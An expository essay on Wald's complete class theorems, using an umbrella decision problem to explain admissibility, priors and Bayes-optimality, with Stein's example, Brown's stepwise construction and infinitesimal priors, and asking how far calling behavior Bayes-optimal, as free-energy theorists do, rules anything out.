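# Complete class theorems and whether calling behavior Bayes-optimal can ever be wrong

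## Decision rules, losses and priors, with an example

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to act on uncertain evidence. Much of it goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) is one of the original papers. The complete class theorems, which are among its central results, connect two standards for judging a way of making decisions. A way of deciding meets the first standard if no alternative does at least as well whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in some case. It meets the second if it gives the lowest average loss for somebody who holds particular beliefs about what the facts are likely to be. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) traces the connection to Wald and states its simplest form, which is that when only finitely many states of the world are possible, any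 way of deciding that meets the first standard also meets the second for some set of beliefs.

Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain behavior by calling it "Bayes-optimal", meaning roughly that it is the best an agent could do given its prior beliefs and its aims. But if every sensible way of acting is optimal for an agent with suitable beliefs and aims, it is unclear what we learn from calling an agent Bayes-optimal. A woman who carries an umbrella under a blue sky may be planning badly, or she may be planning well but expect rain or mind getting wet more than most people do.

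The question comes up most sharply around the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to the principle, one can describe any system that persists as minimizing variational free energy, a bound on the surprisal of its observations. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is, and equals the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the system's own model. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) explains that variational free energy is tractable, while surprisal is not. Active inference is the modeling approach based on the principle. In it, an agent's actions fulfill its model's predictions, so a man whose model predicts that he will stay dry takes an umbrella.

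Free-energy theorists have cited the complete class theorem to support describing behavior as Bayes-optimal, but they state it differently. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) says that for any pair of behaviors and preferences, some priors make the behavior Bayes-optimal. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) says that any *admissible* decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and that this pair need not be unique. An important difference is that only the 2012 version includes the word "admissible".

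### The parts of a decision problem

Someone leaving the house has to decide whether to take an umbrella. It will either rain or stay dry, and the only evidence is whether the sky is dark or clear.

A *state*, θ, is a way the world might be, here rain or dry. The person deciding doesn't know which state is the true one. An *observation*, x, is what the person sees before acting, here a dark or clear sky. An *action*, a, is what the person then does, here carrying the umbrella or leaving it at home.

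The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability of observation x in state θ. Suppose the sky is dark with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.3 before a dry day. The sky is then clear with probability 0.2 before rain and 0.7 before a dry day.

The *loss function*, L(θ, a), gives how bad each action is in each state. Leaving the umbrella at home in rain has a loss of 10, carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 2, and the other two combinations have a loss of 0. The units are arbitrary. Economists usually work with utility or reward instead, which is loss with the sign reversed. Carrying an umbrella in rain has zero loss because it is the best action in that state, even if rain is unpleasant. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that a loss measures how far off a decision was compared with the other decisions available, while a utility can also record that some states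 are better to be in than others. Adding 50 to both losses for rain would make rainy days look worse without changing the case for carrying the umbrella.

A *decision rule*, or policy, written δ, maps what a person observes to what they do. It covers every possible observation in advance, including those that never occur. If the sky can be dark or clear, and the person can carry an umbrella or not, there are four deterministic rules: always carry, never carry, carry if dark, and carry if clear. A rule can also randomize, for example by tossing a coin whenever the sky is clear.

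To compare rules, statisticians use the *risk function*, which is the average loss of a rule, worked out separately for each state:

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ p(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))

The sum is over the possible observations. If a rule makes random choices, its risk is also averaged over those choices. When rain is coming, the rule "carry if dark" is wrong only if the sky is clear, which has probability 0.2, so its risk in rain is 0.2 × 10 = 2. On a dry day it is wrong only if the sky is dark, which has probability 0.3, so its risk is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The other risks are calculated the same way.

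| Rule | Risk in rain | Risk in dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 2 |
| Never carry | 10 | 0 |
| Carry if dark | 2 | 0.6 |
| Carry if clear | 8 | 1.4 |

So far, the problem includes no beliefs about how likely rain is. The likelihood gives the chance of a dark sky if rain is coming, but not the chance of rain itself.

### Domination and admissibility

A rule δ′ *dominates* a rule δ when its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. In symbols, R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) for every θ, with strict inequality for some θ. "Carry if dark" dominates "carry if clear" because its risk is 2 rather than 8 in rain and 0.6 rather than 1.4 in dry weather. Ignoring the sky and tossing a fair coin to choose between always carrying and never carrying also dominates "carry if clear", with a risk of 5 in rain and 1 in dry weather.

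A rule is *admissible* when no rule dominates it, and inadmissible otherwise. The other three deterministic rules are all admissible. "Always carry" is the only rule with zero risk in rain, and "never carry" is the only rule with zero risk in dry weather, so no rule dominates either. "Carry if dark" is admissible because any other rule with a risk of at most 2 in rain, including randomized rules, has a risk above 0.6 in dry weather.

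An admissible rule can still be a bad one. Never carry is admissible, but it would be a foolish policy in a city as rainy as Bergen. *Decision Theory Basics* (Nobel, 2025) calls admissibility a weak criterion and gives an example from estimation. A statistician sees several tosses of a coin of unknown bias and has to guess its probability of heads, and the loss is the square of the error. Guessing from the first toss alone is inadmissible, since the average over all the tosses does better. Ignoring the tosses and always answering one half is admissible, because no rule can beat that answer if the coin is fair.

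Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. In the umbrella problem, "always carry" is admissible and "carry if clear" is not, yet "carry if clear" has the lower risk on dry days, 1.4 against 2. It is inadmissible because some other rule beats it everywhere. Rougier counts even that against a rule only if the two rules are about equally easy to compute. The loss function in a textbook problem leaves out the effort of deciding, which may be a large part of the total loss for a brain or a computer.

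### Priors and the Bayes choice

Three admissible rules remain, and the risk function alone cannot choose between them. One way to choose is to bring in beliefs. A *prior*, π(θ), gives a probability to each state before anyone observes anything. Weighting the risks by the prior turns each rule's pair of numbers into a single one, the *Bayes risk*:

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ)

A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior when no other rule has a lower Bayes risk under it. Suppose the person gives rain a probability of 0.2. Then "always carry" has a Bayes risk of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, "never carry" has 2.0, "carry if clear" has 2.72, and "carry if dark" has 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88. "Carry if dark" is therefore the best of the four. Choosing among the rules at random cannot improve on it, because the Bayes risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the Bayes risks of its rules.

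Comparing whole rules is manageable with four of them and hopeless with four million. There is a shortcut, which is to wait for the observation and decide then. The *posterior*, π(θ | x), is the probability of each state once the observation is in, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

π(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / Σ_θ′ p(x | θ′) π(θ′)

Suppose the sky is dark. Rain with a dark sky has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A dry day with a dark sky has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The total probability of a dark sky is therefore 0.40, and the posterior probability of rain is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Carrying it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The Bayes choice is to carry it, even though the person still thinks a dry day is more likely. With these losses, carrying has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above one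 in six.

Under a clear sky, the posterior probability of rain drops to 0.04 / 0.60, or about 0.07. The expected loss is then about 0.67 for leaving the umbrella and about 1.87 for carrying it, so the person leaves it. Together, the two choices form the rule "carry if dark", which also came out best when whole rules were compared. Rougier proves that choosing the best action for each observation separately always minimizes the Bayes risk. This works because the Bayes risk is a sum with one term for each observation, and the action taken under a dark sky affects only the dark-sky term. Here the sum is 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.60 × 0.67, which again comes to 0.88.

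Bayes-optimality is defined by what a rule does, not by how a person arrives at it. Someone who has never heard of probability and takes an umbrella under dark skies out of habit follows the same rule as someone who calculates the probabilities, so by this definition both are equally Bayes-optimal for a prior of 0.2.

Other priors lead to other rules. The lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* show this with a commuter who has no forecast and must choose between a bicycle, a car, public transport and staying at home. The bicycle has a loss of 8 in rain and 0 in sun, the car 3 and 5, public transport 5 and 2, and staying at home 25 in either. A commuter who gives sun a probability of 0.9 should cycle, one who thinks rain and sun equally likely should take public transport, and one who gives rain a probability of 0.9 should drive. Staying at home is never the best choice, because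 it has the largest loss in either weather. van Rooyen (2025) concludes more generally in *On Experiments* that, for someone who minimizes expected loss, asking which probabilities to hold is the same as asking which admissible action to take. This equivalence can guide the commuter's decision, but an observer can also use it to infer the commuter's beliefs from the choice, and most of the dispute over Bayesian explanation is about how far such inferences can be trusted.

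The backward reading has a limit in the umbrella problem, because no prior makes "carry if clear" optimal. "Carry if dark" has lower risk in both rain and dry weather, so its average risk is lower under any prior. This assumes that the losses and likelihood are fixed. An observer who can change those too has more ways to make a rule optimal, and the free-energy literature allows a good deal of this freedom. A prior and a likelihood together form a *generative model*, an agent's full account of how its observations arise. Active inference uses *prior preferences*, a probability distribution over outcomes, in place of a loss function. A *pairing* is a prior and a loss function offered together as an account of one body of behavior.

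### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

Critics of these explanations often call them unfalsifiable, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. A claim is falsifiable, in the sense Karl Popper introduced in 1934, if it rules out some possible observation. A theorem rules out none, because it follows from its assumptions by logic. No diary of wet and dry walks could refute the arithmetic showing that "carry if dark" dominates "carry if clear", and this is not a fault in the arithmetic. A framework is a recipe for building models, such as "describe the agent by a prior, a likelihood and a loss function". It excludes nothing until somebody specifies these, so researchers can test it only by seeing whether models built with it do better than models built on some other plan. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*,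 defend Bayesian accounts of the mind partly on this ground, complaining that critics had not compared the framework with specific alternatives. A model may also be so flexible that it fits any data. Suppose a psychologist explains a man's umbrella habits by a prior and a loss function, and chooses new ones after every walk. If the man carries the umbrella under a clear sky, he expected rain; if he leaves it at home under a dark one, he does not mind getting wet. Here the charge of unfalsifiability is damaging, because the psychologist would have seemed to explain the man's behavior whatever he had done.

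In a 2018 interview, *Of woodlice and men*, Friston compared the free-energy principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics and said that it "cannot be falsified". The hypotheses he offered for testing were about how brains implement the principle, such as predictive coding, in which layers of the brain exchange predictions and errors. Friston and Sobrado's *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (2026) still describes the principle as a tool, a rule or a method, and "not a theory".

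## What the complete class theorem proves

Wald was working on problems in statistics, not trying to describe minds. When he entered the field in the late 1930s, it had one body of theory for estimating unknown quantities and another for testing hypotheses. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, credits Wald's 1939 paper with a common approach to both. The paper already contained the concepts of loss, risk, admissibility and Bayes solutions, though not always under those names. During the Second World War Wald worked on inspection plans for mass-produced goods, in which an inspector draws items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the whole batch.

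A *complete class* is a set of rules such that each rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician who knows a complete class can ignore all other rules. Wald proved that in many problems the rules that are Bayes-optimal for some prior form such a class. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, cite a 1947 paper for early examples of complete class theorems, and the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald* (Freeman, 2008) describes how Wald's 1950 book brought them together with his earlier work. Wald's decision-maker was always a statistician, and he defined loss as what the statistician suffers from a decision when a given distribution is the true one. His result doesn't require anyone to believe the priors. Rougier explains that frequentist statisticians dislike priors and so need another way to narrow the choice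 of rules, and that they accept discarding inadmissible ones.

### The theorem for finitely many states

The theorem starts from a decision problem with a finite list of states θ₁, …, θₖ, a fixed likelihood and a fixed loss function. All risks are finite, and the person deciding may choose among rules at random. Under these conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Written out, if no rule dominates δ, then there are weights π₁, …, πₖ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, such that

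Σᵢ πᵢ R(θᵢ, δ) ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ R(θᵢ, δ′) for every rule δ′.

The prior is the only thing left to adjust. Versions of the claim that leave the loss free as well exclude far less.

The proof is geometric, and with two states it can be drawn on a graph. Each rule is a point, with its risk in rain on the horizontal axis and its risk on a dry day on the vertical axis. "Always carry" is at (0, 2), "never carry" at (10, 0), "carry if dark" at (2, 0.6) and "carry if clear" at (8, 1.4). Lower risk is better on both axes, so the good rules lie toward the lower left.

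A person can also mix two rules, following one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. In each state, the mixture's risk is the corresponding weighted average of the two rules' risks, so its point on the graph lies on the straight line between theirs. In his lecture notes, Henrik Hult uses this fact to prove that the set of attainable points is *convex*, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In the umbrella problem, the set is a parallelogram with the four deterministic rules at its corners. Ignoring the sky and tossing a fair coin corresponds to the point at its center, (5, 1).

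Suppose an admissible rule δ has risks r = (r₁, …, rₖ), and consider the region of points whose coordinates are all smaller than those of r. With two states, this is the quadrant below and to the left of r. A rule in that region would do better than δ in every state, so because δ is admissible, the region does not overlap the attainable set. Both sets are convex, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) fits between them. That is, there are a nonzero vector v and a number c such that v·z ≥ c for every attainable point z and v·y ≤ c for every point y in the region below r.

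The vector v is the *normal* of the boundary, the direction at right angles to it. None of its entries can be negative. If vᵢ were negative, we could lower coordinate i of y indefinitely without leaving the region, and v·y would eventually exceed c. (Hult uses this argument in proving the minimax theorem, a related result about rules with the lowest worst-case risk.) Dividing each entry of v by the sum of the entries gives nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and these weights are the prior π.

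We still need to check that δ is optimal for π. The point r is attainable and is also the corner of the region below it, so v·r = c. Every attainable z therefore has v·z ≥ v·r. After the division, v·r is the Bayes risk of δ under π, so no rule has a lower Bayes risk under π.

For "carry if dark", one such boundary is the line

0.2 × (risk in rain) + 0.8 × (risk on a dry day) = 0.88.

The coefficients are the prior probabilities from the earlier calculation, so the left-hand side is a rule's Bayes risk under that prior. It equals 0.88 at (2, 0.6) and is higher at the other three corners, so the whole parallelogram lies on or above the line.

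The theorem would be false without the mixtures. In the commuter example, the car has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sun, and public transport has a loss of 5 in rain and 2 in sun. If there is also a taxi with a loss of 4.5 in rain and 4 in sun, no single alternative dominates it, because the car is worse in sun and both public transport and the bicycle are worse in rain. But tossing a coin between the car and public transport gives an average loss of 4 in rain and 3.5 in sun, which is better than the taxi in both. Under any prior, either the car or public transport has a lower expected loss than the taxi, so for commuters who could not toss coins, the taxi would be admissible but never Bayes-optimal. Rougier widens the set of rules to include random ones because of cases like this.

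### Which priors fit which umbrella habits

Rougier also uses the construction in reverse, to find the optimal rule for a given prior. If rain has probability p, points with equal Bayes risk lie on a line of slope −p/(1 − p). A line raised from below the parallelogram at this fixed slope first touches it at a rule that is Bayes-optimal for p. When p is small, the line is nearly flat and first touches at "never carry". As p grows, the line steepens, and the point of contact jumps to "carry if dark" and later to "always carry".

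Each jump happens where two rules have the same Bayes risk. "Never carry" has a Bayes risk of 10p, "carry if dark" has 0.6 + 1.4p, and "always carry" has 2 − 2p. The first two are equal at p = 3/43, or about 0.070, and the last two at p = 7/17, or about 0.412.

| Prior probability of rain | Bayes-optimal rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.070 | Never carry |
| Between 0.070 and 0.412 | Carry if dark |
| Above 0.412 | Always carry |

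"Carry if clear" does not appear because no prior makes it optimal. It sits on the far side of the parallelogram, so a line moving up from the lower left always touches another point first.

"Carry if dark" is Bayes-optimal for a range of priors because it is at a corner of the parallelogram, and lines of many slopes can touch a corner. Suppose instead that someone always carries the umbrella under a dark sky and tosses a coin to decide under a clear one. The risks are 1 in rain and 1.3 on a dry day, halfway along the edge between "carry if dark" and "always carry". The only line that touches the parallelogram there lies along that edge, so this habit is Bayes-optimal only if the prior probability of rain is exactly 7/17. Someone who thinks rain is even slightly less likely should leave the umbrella at home whenever the sky is clear.

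With the loss and likelihood fixed, most habits are not Bayes-optimal for any prior. We can describe any habit by two probabilities, that of carrying the umbrella under a dark sky and that of carrying it under a clear one. A habit is Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when the first is 1 or the second is 0. So a person who sometimes leaves the umbrella behind under a dark sky and sometimes takes it under a clear one is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

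Like the definition of Bayes-optimality, the theorem has no bearing on how a person arrives at a habit. The prior in the proof is the slope of a line touching a set of points, and the proof doesn't require the person to represent it. The prior doesn't have to match the weather either, so someone in Bergen who never carries an umbrella is Bayes-optimal for any prior below 0.070, however often it rains there.

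### From Bayes-optimal back to admissible

The converse of the theorem is only partly true. A Bayes-optimal rule is admissible if its prior has *full support*, meaning that the prior gives every state a positive probability. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* has a short proof. Suppose δ is Bayes-optimal for such a prior π but some δ′ dominates it. Then R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) in every state θ, and the inequality is strict in at least one. Since π gives every state positive weight, averaging over π gives δ′ a strictly lower Bayes risk than δ, which contradicts the optimality of δ.

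The argument fails without full support, because the prior may give zero probability to the state in which δ′ does better. Suppose a person can also leave the umbrella at home and wear suede shoes, with a loss of 0 on a dry day and 15 in rain. Wearing ordinary shoes and never carrying the umbrella dominates this, because the loss is also 0 on a dry day but only 10 in rain. For a person who is certain of dry weather, both rules have an expected loss of 0, so both are Bayes-optimal even though the suede-shoe rule is inadmissible. This can happen only when rules tie. If a prior has only one Bayes-optimal rule, that rule is admissible whatever the prior's support, because any rule that dominated it would also be Bayes-optimal.

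Rougier states a stronger version of the theorem, in which every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some positive prior. According to Duanmu and colleagues, this holds when the available rules consist of finitely many rules and their mixtures. The umbrella problem meets this condition, but a problem with infinitely many actions may not. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain, a, and receives a penalty of a² if the day is dry and (1 − a)² if it rains. Announcing zero is admissible, since every other announcement is penalized on a dry day. But a forecaster who gives rain a probability p minimizes the expected penalty by announcing p, so announcing zero is Bayes-optimal only for a forecaster who is certain that it will stay dry.

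For the Bayes-optimal rules to form a complete class, every rule outside the class must also be dominated by a rule inside it. Duanmu and Roy give an example with only one state in which this fails. The decision-maker picks a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Half of any number would have been a better choice, so there is no best choice and no admissible rule. The attainable set does not include its lower endpoint, 0. This cannot happen with finitely many observations and actions, because the attainable set is then a polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, with its edges included. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with finitely many distributions and decisions. A complete class is minimal if it contains no smaller complete class, and Hult proves that a minimal complete class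 consists of exactly the admissible rules.

### Infinitely many states

Rain or dry has only two states, but many unknowns, such as temperature, can take any value in a continuous range. For these, admissible and Bayes-optimal rules do not strictly coincide, though Rougier assumes that they do "for practical purposes".

Suppose the outdoor temperature θ could be any real number. A thermometer shows x, which is θ plus a normally distributed error with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The obvious rule is to report the reading unchanged, δ(x) = x, which has a risk of 1 at every temperature. Duanmu and Roy cite this rule as admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

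Taking the reading x at face value is not Bayes-optimal for a person whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance K. That person's best estimate is Kx/(K + 1), which pulls the reading toward 0 and has a Bayes risk of K/(K + 1). If K is 99, the person reduces every reading by 1 percent and has a Bayes risk of 0.99, compared with 1 for taking readings at face value. Priors of other shapes call for different corrections, but all of them call for correcting at least some readings, because sufficiently extreme temperatures are improbable under any real probability distribution.

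Blyth's method shows that the rule is still admissible. Under the prior with variance K, no rule can improve on the unchanged reading by more than 1 − K/(K + 1), which is 1/(K + 1). Suppose some rule dominated it. Risk functions in this problem are continuous, so that rule would be better by at least some ε > 0 over an interval of temperatures, and its advantage in Bayes risk would be at least ε times the prior probability of the interval. As K grows, that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, much more slowly than 1/(K + 1). When K is a million, for example, the largest possible improvement is about 0.000001, while the interval from −1 to 1 still has a probability of about 0.0008. For a large enough K, the dominating rule's advantage would have to exceed 1/(K + 1), which is impossible, so no rule dominates the unchanged reading.

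Statisticians have restored the link between the two standards by loosening the definition of Bayes-optimal to include limits of Bayes rules. The unchanged reading is such a limit, because Kx/(K + 1) approaches x as K increases. Duanmu and Roy describe a line of theorems, begun by Wald, in which every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. One version requires, among other conditions, that the loss be strictly convex in the estimate and grow without bound as the estimate goes to infinity.

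The other repair is to allow an *improper* prior, whose total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. One example gives equal weight to all intervals of the same length on the number line. If we use this prior in Bayes' theorem anyway, the posterior after a reading of x is a normal distribution centered on x, and the best estimate is x. Such rules are called *generalized Bayes*. For the normal distribution and others in the same broad family, every admissible estimator is generalized Bayes, again under conditions on the loss.

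One can also keep ordinary priors and restrict the states. Suppose the temperature must lie between −60 and 60 degrees, endpoints included. This range is *compact*, which for sets of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. When the states and actions are both compact and the likelihood, loss and risk functions are continuous, the Bayes rules again form a complete class. Reporting every reading unchanged is then inadmissible, since it would be better to report 60 after a reading of 61. Duanmu and Roy prove that, for compact sets of states with continuous risk functions, a rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior if and only if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. This condition is weaker than admissibility, and it is enough for the separation argument in the finite case.

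Wald thought this restriction on the states might often be acceptable in applications, but found it unsatisfactory in theory. In his 1949 paper he dropped the compactness requirement for discrete observations and replaced it with a weaker one for continuous observations. He also stopped requiring the loss to be continuous, because in testing, a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one is often discontinuous.

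### Stein's example

Some limits of Bayes rules and some generalized Bayes rules are inadmissible. The best-known case extends the thermometer problem to several temperatures at once. There are p cities, each with its own thermometer and an independent error of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting all the readings unchanged has a risk of p. As with one city, this rule is a limit of Bayes rules and is generalized Bayes for the flat prior. But it is admissible only if there are one or two cities.

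Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown’s Work on Admissibility*, recounts how Charles Stein tried without success to extend the result to three dimensions and then, in 1956, proved the opposite. With three or more cities, another rule has lower risk whatever the true temperatures are. In 1961 James and Stein published an explicit one:

δ(x) = (1 − (p − 2)/|x|²) x

Here |x|² is the sum of the squared readings. The rule multiplies all the readings by the same factor, which usually pulls them toward zero. If the readings are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, the sum of squares is 9 and the factor is 8/9, so the estimates are about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. The weather in the cities need not be related.

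An identity that Stein found later gives the risk of this rule as

R(θ, δ) = p − (p − 2)² E[1/|x|²],

where E is the average over possible readings. The subtracted term is positive for every θ, so the risk is always below p. The gain is largest when all the true temperatures are zero. Then E[1/|x|²] equals 1/(p − 2), and the risk comes to 2 for any number of cities. With ten cities that is 2 against 10. When the true temperatures are far from zero the two rules have almost the same risk, but James and Stein's remains slightly better.

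Blyth's method works with one city but not with three. With p cities and a normal prior of variance K for each, the largest possible improvement in Bayes risk is p/(K + 1). As K grows, the prior probability of any bounded region of temperatures shrinks in proportion to K^(−p/2). With one city, this probability shrinks more slowly than the possible improvement, which produced the contradiction. With three, it shrinks faster, so there is no contradiction. With two, they shrink at the same rate, and a proof of admissibility needs more carefully chosen priors.

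According to Johnstone, the statistician Lawrence Brown showed that the break between two and three dimensions holds for many other distributions and loss functions. In 1971 Brown connected the break to random paths by proving that, under certain conditions, a generalized Bayes estimator of normal means is admissible exactly when an associated random path is sure to return. A particle moving at random in a plane is certain to come back near its starting point, but in three dimensions it may drift away permanently.

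The converse for priors with full support does not rule out Stein's example, even though a flat prior gives weight to every region. The proof of the converse requires one rule to have a smaller Bayes risk than the other, but under the flat prior, the unchanged readings and James and Stein's rule both have infinite Bayes risk.

The example also depends on adding up the errors. James and Stein's rule lowers the total, but it can raise the expected error for a particular city. Brown considered the case where no one knows how much each city's error matters relative to the others, so a rule counts as better only if it is at least as good under every allowed weighting. No rule beats the unchanged readings if the weights may be any nonnegative numbers, but some rule does if there is a limit on how much more one city can matter than another. So changing the loss can change whether a rule is admissible,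 even when the likelihood stays the same.

### Brown's stepwise construction

Sometimes there are infinitely many possible states but only finitely many possible observations. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and has to estimate its probability of heads, θ, with squared error as the loss. θ can be any number from 0 to 1, but the number of heads can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A natural rule is to report the observed frequency of heads, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

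This rule is admissible, but no single prior fully accounts for it. A person who estimates exactly 0 after seeing no heads must then be certain that the coin never lands heads, so the prior can include only coins that always land tails and coins that always land heads. Under that prior, a mixture of heads and tails is impossible, so any estimate after a mixture is as good as any other. A rule that instead answers 0.9 after one head and 0.1 after two would also be Bayes-optimal for this prior, but it is inadmissible because swapping those two answers lowers the risk for most values of θ and never raises it.

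Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, handles such cases in steps. We choose a prior and find the Bayes-optimal action for each observation that has positive probability under that prior. We then choose a new prior for a modified problem that contains only the remaining observations, and repeat until none remain.

The coin example takes two steps. The first prior gives probability one half to a coin that always lands heads and one half to a coin that always lands tails, so the estimate is 1 after three heads and 0 after none. The modified problem then assumes that the tosses came out mixed, which makes the chance of one head 1 − θ and the chance of two heads θ. If the second prior is uniform over all values of θ from 0 to 1, the Bayes estimate is 1/3 after one head and 2/3 after two. Together, the two steps give the observed frequency.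 They can never give 0.9 after one head and 0.1 after two, because no prior in the modified problem gives a higher estimate after one head than after two.

The construction also shows why the observed frequency is admissible. Its risk is zero when the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so a rule that dominated it would have to match it after three heads and after no heads. That rule could then do better only after mixed results, but there the observed frequency is the only Bayes-optimal choice for the second prior.

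Brown's theorem covers most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations. The rules produced by the steps form a complete class, which is minimal if the loss is strictly convex. Johnstone notes that each step uses a proper prior, one that sums to 1. Brown and Farrell needed generalized Bayes rules at the steps when the set of possible observations was countably infinite.

### Priors with infinitesimal weights

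The two priors for the coin work like a single prior in which the second has a vanishingly small weight. The second prior has no effect until we observe something the first excludes. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser make a related idea precise for decision problems in general, using nonstandard analysis. This branch of mathematics adds *infinitesimals* to the real numbers, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The enlarged system also contains infinite numbers and allows infinitesimal probabilities.

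In this setting, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal among the ordinary rules for some prior in the enlarged system that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The result requires that rules can be mixed, risks are finite and the loss has a lower bound, but it does not require compactness or continuity.

The proof builds on the theorem for finitely many states. Duanmu and colleagues prove that if we compare an admissible rule with only finitely many other rules and their mixtures, finitely many states are enough to show that none of those rules or mixtures dominates it. The finite theorem then supplies a prior with positive weights for each such comparison. Saturation, a principle of nonstandard analysis, yields a single prior in the enlarged system that works for all the comparisons at once.

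In the thermometer example, suppose the temperature has a normal prior with infinite variance K, so that every bounded range of temperatures has an infinitesimal probability. Reporting the reading x unchanged has a Bayes risk of 1, which is infinitesimally higher than the lowest possible Bayes risk, K/(K + 1). Reporting Kx/(K + 1) achieves that minimum, so it is slightly better. The theorem avoids this problem by comparing the unchanged reading only with ordinary rules, which don't include Kx/(K + 1) when K is infinite. An earlier result by Duanmu and Roy compared rules with everything in the enlarged system, but it ignored infinitesimal differences in Bayes risk and gave only the weaker form of admissibility. With three cities, no prior of the new kind makes the unchanged readings optimal, because James and Stein's rule is an ordinary rule and does better.

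Duanmu and colleagues argue that their priors, unlike improper priors, are not a weakened kind of prior. The weights still add up to 1 within the enlarged system. They also used the method to settle a question about the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines two samples with the same mean but unknown and possibly different variances. They proved that it is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators.

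The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but saturation does not provide a way to calculate it. The prior would also be hard to observe, because ordinary betting odds cannot distinguish an infinitesimal probability from zero. Two people who differ only in their infinitesimal weights would therefore accept the same bets before seeing the evidence. They may act differently only after an observation to which both had given a probability of zero or nearly zero. In the coin example, they would have to see a mixed result from a coin that both were all but certain would always land the same way.

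## What has to be held fixed before any behavior is ruled out

The complete class theorem lets an observer adjust only the prior. Observers who want to call some behavior Bayes-optimal often adjust more, for example by supposing that the person misreads the evidence or has unusual aims. Each extra adjustment gives a different claim, but people cite the same theorem for all of them, and the wording in free-energy papers doesn't always show which claim they mean. The table lists the claims. A tie means that another action has an equally low expected loss.

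| Fixed | Free | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and likelihood | Prior | Rules that are optimal for no prior, such as "carry if clear" |
| Loss | Prior and likelihood | Rules that ever make a choice that some alternative or mixture beats in every state |
| Likelihood | Prior and loss, ties allowed | Nothing |
| Likelihood | Prior and loss, no ties | Some rules, whenever there are more possible observations than states |
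| Nothing | Prior, likelihood and loss, no ties | No deterministic rule |
| Likelihood | Prior, and a loss that may vary with the observation, no ties | No deterministic rule |

The top row states the theorem for finitely many states. The rows without ties leave out randomized rules, because tossing a coin to choose between two actions can be optimal only if the two are tied.

### Only the loss fixed

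Suppose a woman has the usual umbrella losses and gives rain a probability of 0.2, but reads the sky backwards, believing it is dark with probability 0.3 before rain and 0.8 before a dry day. When she sees a clear sky, her posterior probability of rain is 0.14 / 0.30, or about 0.47. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected loss of about 4.7 and carrying it about 1.1, so she carries it. When she sees a dark sky, her posterior is 0.06 / 0.70, or about 0.09, which is below one in six, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

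"Carry if clear" is therefore Bayes-optimal for her, although it is not optimal for anyone who reads the sky correctly. But if it actually rains one day in five, it gives her an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.88 for "carry if dark".

If the likelihood isn't held fixed, no umbrella habit can be ruled out. Someone who thinks the sky carries no information about rain, and who gives rain a probability of exactly one in six, expects the same loss from carrying the umbrella as from leaving it. Every habit is then optimal for that person, including deciding by coin toss whatever the sky looks like.

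Some actions stay excluded because another available action is better in every state. Suppose a second umbrella at the door works as well as the first, but using it adds 1 to the loss. Its losses are 1 in rain and 3 on a dry day, compared with 0 and 2 for the first. No belief about the weather, including one formed by misreading the sky, could make it the better choice.

The economist David Pearce proved the general result in 1984, in work on games. With finitely many states and actions, an action is best for some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the available actions has a lower expected loss in every state. The geometric proof of the complete class theorem also works here, with the losses of actions in place of the risks of rules. When there are finitely many states, Pearce's condition is the same as the one Duanmu and Roy use for compact sets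 of states.

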